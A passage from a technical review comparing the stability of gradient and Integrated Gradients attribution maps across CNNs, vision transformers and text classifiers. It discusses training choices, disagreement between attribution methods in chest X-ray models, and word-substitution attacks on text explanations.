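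Kernelised attention is an unconvincing remedy. It improved the last-layer map's score from 0.47 to 0.33, where lower is better, but an ordinary softmax network already scored 0.14. The improvement also depended on GELU, since very similar functions such as softplus didn't produce it. Mehrpanah and colleagues present the change as a test of their theory rather than a recommendation.

Mehrpanah and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit the theory less well. A large learning rate helped the softmax network on three of the five maps, and the score for the last layer fell from 0.91 to 0.00. Entropy can hardly explain differences of that size, because its average was within a thousandth of the maximum in every softmax network on that dataset. Removing the normalisation therefore can't be strictly necessary for the gains to carry over, although they say it is.

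The softmax networks on Imagenette also spread their attention almost evenly. Ordinary training gave an average entropy of 5.26, equivalent to each patch attending equally to about 190 of the 196 patches. The large learning rate lowered this to 5.03, or about 150 patches. The ordinary network was stable partly because its attention maps barely distinguished one patch from another.

### Ranking models by the stability of their maps

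These results make it hard to call any network's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. Elangovan and Ting argue this as a general position, comparing a claim of stable explanations to a claim of statistical significance that doesn't name the test.

Their evidence is the chest X-ray experiment, which compared LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ maps from three CNNs before and after fine-tuning. They kept only images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so corrected mistakes couldn't account for the changes in the maps. All three networks ended with an AUC (a measure of how well they separate the classes) above 0.99.

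| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 has the most stable explanations with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 has the most stable with Grad-CAM++. InceptionV3's overlap dropped most on COVID-19 images, from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A manufacturer could advertise InceptionV3 as having the most stable explanations by reporting only the LayerCAM results.

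Elangovan and Ting want journals to require at least two attribution methods with different mathematical foundations, and regulators to approve a medical device together with a named attribution method. They also advise developers to prefer networks like DenseNet201, whose overlap hardly depended on the attribution method.

That last piece of advice is based on overlap. By correlation, ResNet50V2 is the most stable network with both methods, although the paper calls its performance universally poor. The conflict may arise because overlap counts every pixel above a fifth of the map's maximum as highlighted, so broad maps overlap a great deal by chance. Two unrelated maps that each highlight 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67. InceptionV3's high overlap and low correlation are what one would expect if the highlighted areas are broad and the attribution values within them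 have been rearranged.

A stability ranking also depends on the type of disturbance. How much the maps change after fine-tuning is weak evidence of how they respond to small changes in the image, and Elangovan and Ting didn't test IG or any transformer.

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues extends the argument to IG and to small input changes. ResNet-50 has the most stable attributions of the eight networks under the plain gradient, and ViT-B/16 has the least stable. MobileViT-v2 is the most stable under IG, and EfficientViT-B2 is the least. Changing only the method moves ViT-B/16 from last place to fifth.

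Elangovan and Ting accept the possible objection that methods should disagree because they measure different things, but they think it supports their case, since a result about one quantity can't represent all of them. This difference in what methods measure also limits the value of agreement between them. A second method is a useful check on a general claim about a model, but a doctor who only ever sees IG maps mainly needs to know how stable those maps are.

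### Separating the causes

Architectures differ in depth, activation function, attention and training recipe all at once. The available experiments isolate some of these better than others.

The cleanest comparison of activation functions is between the ReLU and GELU versions of the same transformer, which Mehrpanah and colleagues trained at the same learning rate. On ViT-B/16, switching from ReLU to GELU lowered the plain gradient's score from 0.11 to 0.07 and IG's from 0.04 to 0.03. On the small transformers, the plain gradient's score barely changed, going from 0.29 to 0.28 on CIFAR-10 and staying at 0.69 on STL-10. IG became slightly less steady on STL-10, where its score rose from 0.39 to 0.42.

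Smoothing had a larger effect on CNNs. When the researchers trained ResNet-34 on STL-10 with softplus instead of ReLU, the plain gradient's score fell from 0.27 to 0.15, though IG's stayed at 0.15. The difference may arise because attention has its own curvature, which a smoother activation function elsewhere in the network doesn't remove.

Changing only the learning rate can matter as much as changing the architecture. Under the search, a large learning rate brought the plain gradient's score on ResNet-50 slightly below the ordinary transformer's 0.11, but under random perturbations ResNet-50's score was still three times the transformer's. The learning rate therefore explains some of the gap between these two networks, but how much depends on the test.

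CNNs and transformers can't use the same training recipe, so any comparison between well-trained versions of the two is partly a comparison of recipes. Transformers became unstable in training when Mehrpanah and colleagues applied one large learning rate to the whole network. They traced the instability to the final classification layer. Its curvature grows with the square of the length of its input vectors, which tend to be long in transformers. They therefore gave that layer a learning rate one tenth of that used for the rest of the network.

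A large learning rate doesn't reliably make IG steadier. It lowered IG's attack score on ResNet-34 from 0.15 to 0.09, much as it had on ResNet-50. On ViT-Tiny it raised the score from 0.10 to 0.11 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.39 to 0.47 on STL-10, although the plain gradient became steadier in both cases. IG also became less steady on ResNet-18.

In tests by Myana and colleagues, IG's relative input stability was about twice as bad on DeiT3 as on ViT-Base. DeiT3 is essentially a plain vision transformer with a revised training recipe, so the recipe may explain the difference, but the two models may also differ in size and training data.

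No experiment here isolates the effect of attention type, because the kernelised transformers also differed from the softmax ones in their learning rates and in the activation function of their other layers. On CIFAR-10, IG's attack score was 0.11 with both types of attention. On STL-10, it was 0.34 with kernelised attention and 0.47 with softmax.

**Depth.** Myana and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradients increasingly resembled random noise as networks grew deeper, and Chen and colleagues found their attribution penalty harder to train in deeper networks. But Mehrpanah and colleagues tested each of three ResNet depths on a different dataset, and the networks of Nishankar and colleagues differ in many ways besides depth, so neither comparison isolates the effect of depth. That would require training the same design at several depths on the same data, with training settings tuned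 for each depth.

Even for IG alone, the ranking of networks changes with the test, so an architecture that resists noise isn't necessarily the one that best resists an attacker. In the random test by Myana and colleagues, the transformer EVA-02 was by far the worst of six networks by relative input stability. When they searched for damaging directions, ResNet101 was the worst and EVA-02 was in the middle.

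### Text classifiers and language models

Most modern text models are transformers, but one can't test them by adding faint noise to the input, because a word can't change by a tiny amount the way a pixel can change from 120 to 121. A text model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. One can add noise to the embedding, but the result usually corresponds to no word, so it couldn't come from real text. A realistic test replaces words with others of similar meaning and requires the prediction to stay the same.

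IG runs from a baseline, such as embeddings of zero, to the embeddings of the actual words. The score of word $t$ is the sum over its embedding's entries:

$$A_t=\sum_j (e_{tj}-e'_{tj})\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{tj}}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $e_t$ is the word's embedding, $e'_t$ is the baseline, and the derivative is taken at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path. Replacing a word changes the map in two ways. The new word has a different embedding, so its own score changes. The gradients along the path change as well, so the scores of all the other words can change too. The first effect is tiny for a pixel but may be large for a word.

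Suppose a model reads a review containing the words "highly recommend" and "pleasant", gives them the strengths $h=1$, $r=1$ and $p=0.4$, and computes the positive score $f=hr+p$. With a zero baseline, IG splits the product equally, so "highly" and "recommend" get 0.5 each and "pleasant" gets 0.4. If "gladly", with a strength of 0.6, replaces "highly", the prediction is still positive, but "gladly" and "recommend" get 0.3 each and "pleasant" keeps 0.4. "Pleasant" now ranks above "recommend", although the substitution changed neither word.

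This example also shows why one should examine the unchanged words separately, since a change in the replaced word's score might reflect its different meaning. Comparing the two maps can also be awkward, because the replacement may split into more pieces than the original, and one then has to add up the pieces' scores first.

Attacks on text have to search through combinations of word replacements. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten possible replacements, there are 1.14 million ways to replace exactly three words. An attacker can shorten the search by first finding the words that influence the map most, then replacing them one at a time.

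Ivankay and colleagues, who had trained image networks with a penalty on attribution change, built attacks of this kind in 2022. They found that word substitutions could considerably alter the attribution maps of text classifiers, including IG maps, without changing the predicted class. They later used a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. In 2023 they adapted adversarial training and their attribution penalty to biomedical text. Both kinds of remedy can be applied to text in principle, but text has no direct counterpart to a limit on the change per pixel, and the result depends on which substitutions the researchers count as harmless.

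Such tests require much more computation on large language models. The earlier figures for these models, roughly 500 to 1,000 steps per IG map, concern the accuracy of the numerical sum, not stability under substitution. Trying ten replacements for each of 20 words in a short sentence requires 200 maps, or 100,000 gradient computations at 500 steps each. An attacker who needs several rounds of replacement would have to repeat much of that work.

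A language model that writes an answer also lacks a single class score, so researchers have to choose what to explain, such as the probability of the next word or of a whole answer. They also have to define when a prediction has stayed the same, because the model may phrase the same answer differently after a substitution. If they keep explaining the original answer, they may be measuring stability for text that the model would no longer write. Some of the change in the map comes from explaining different words if they switch to the new answer.
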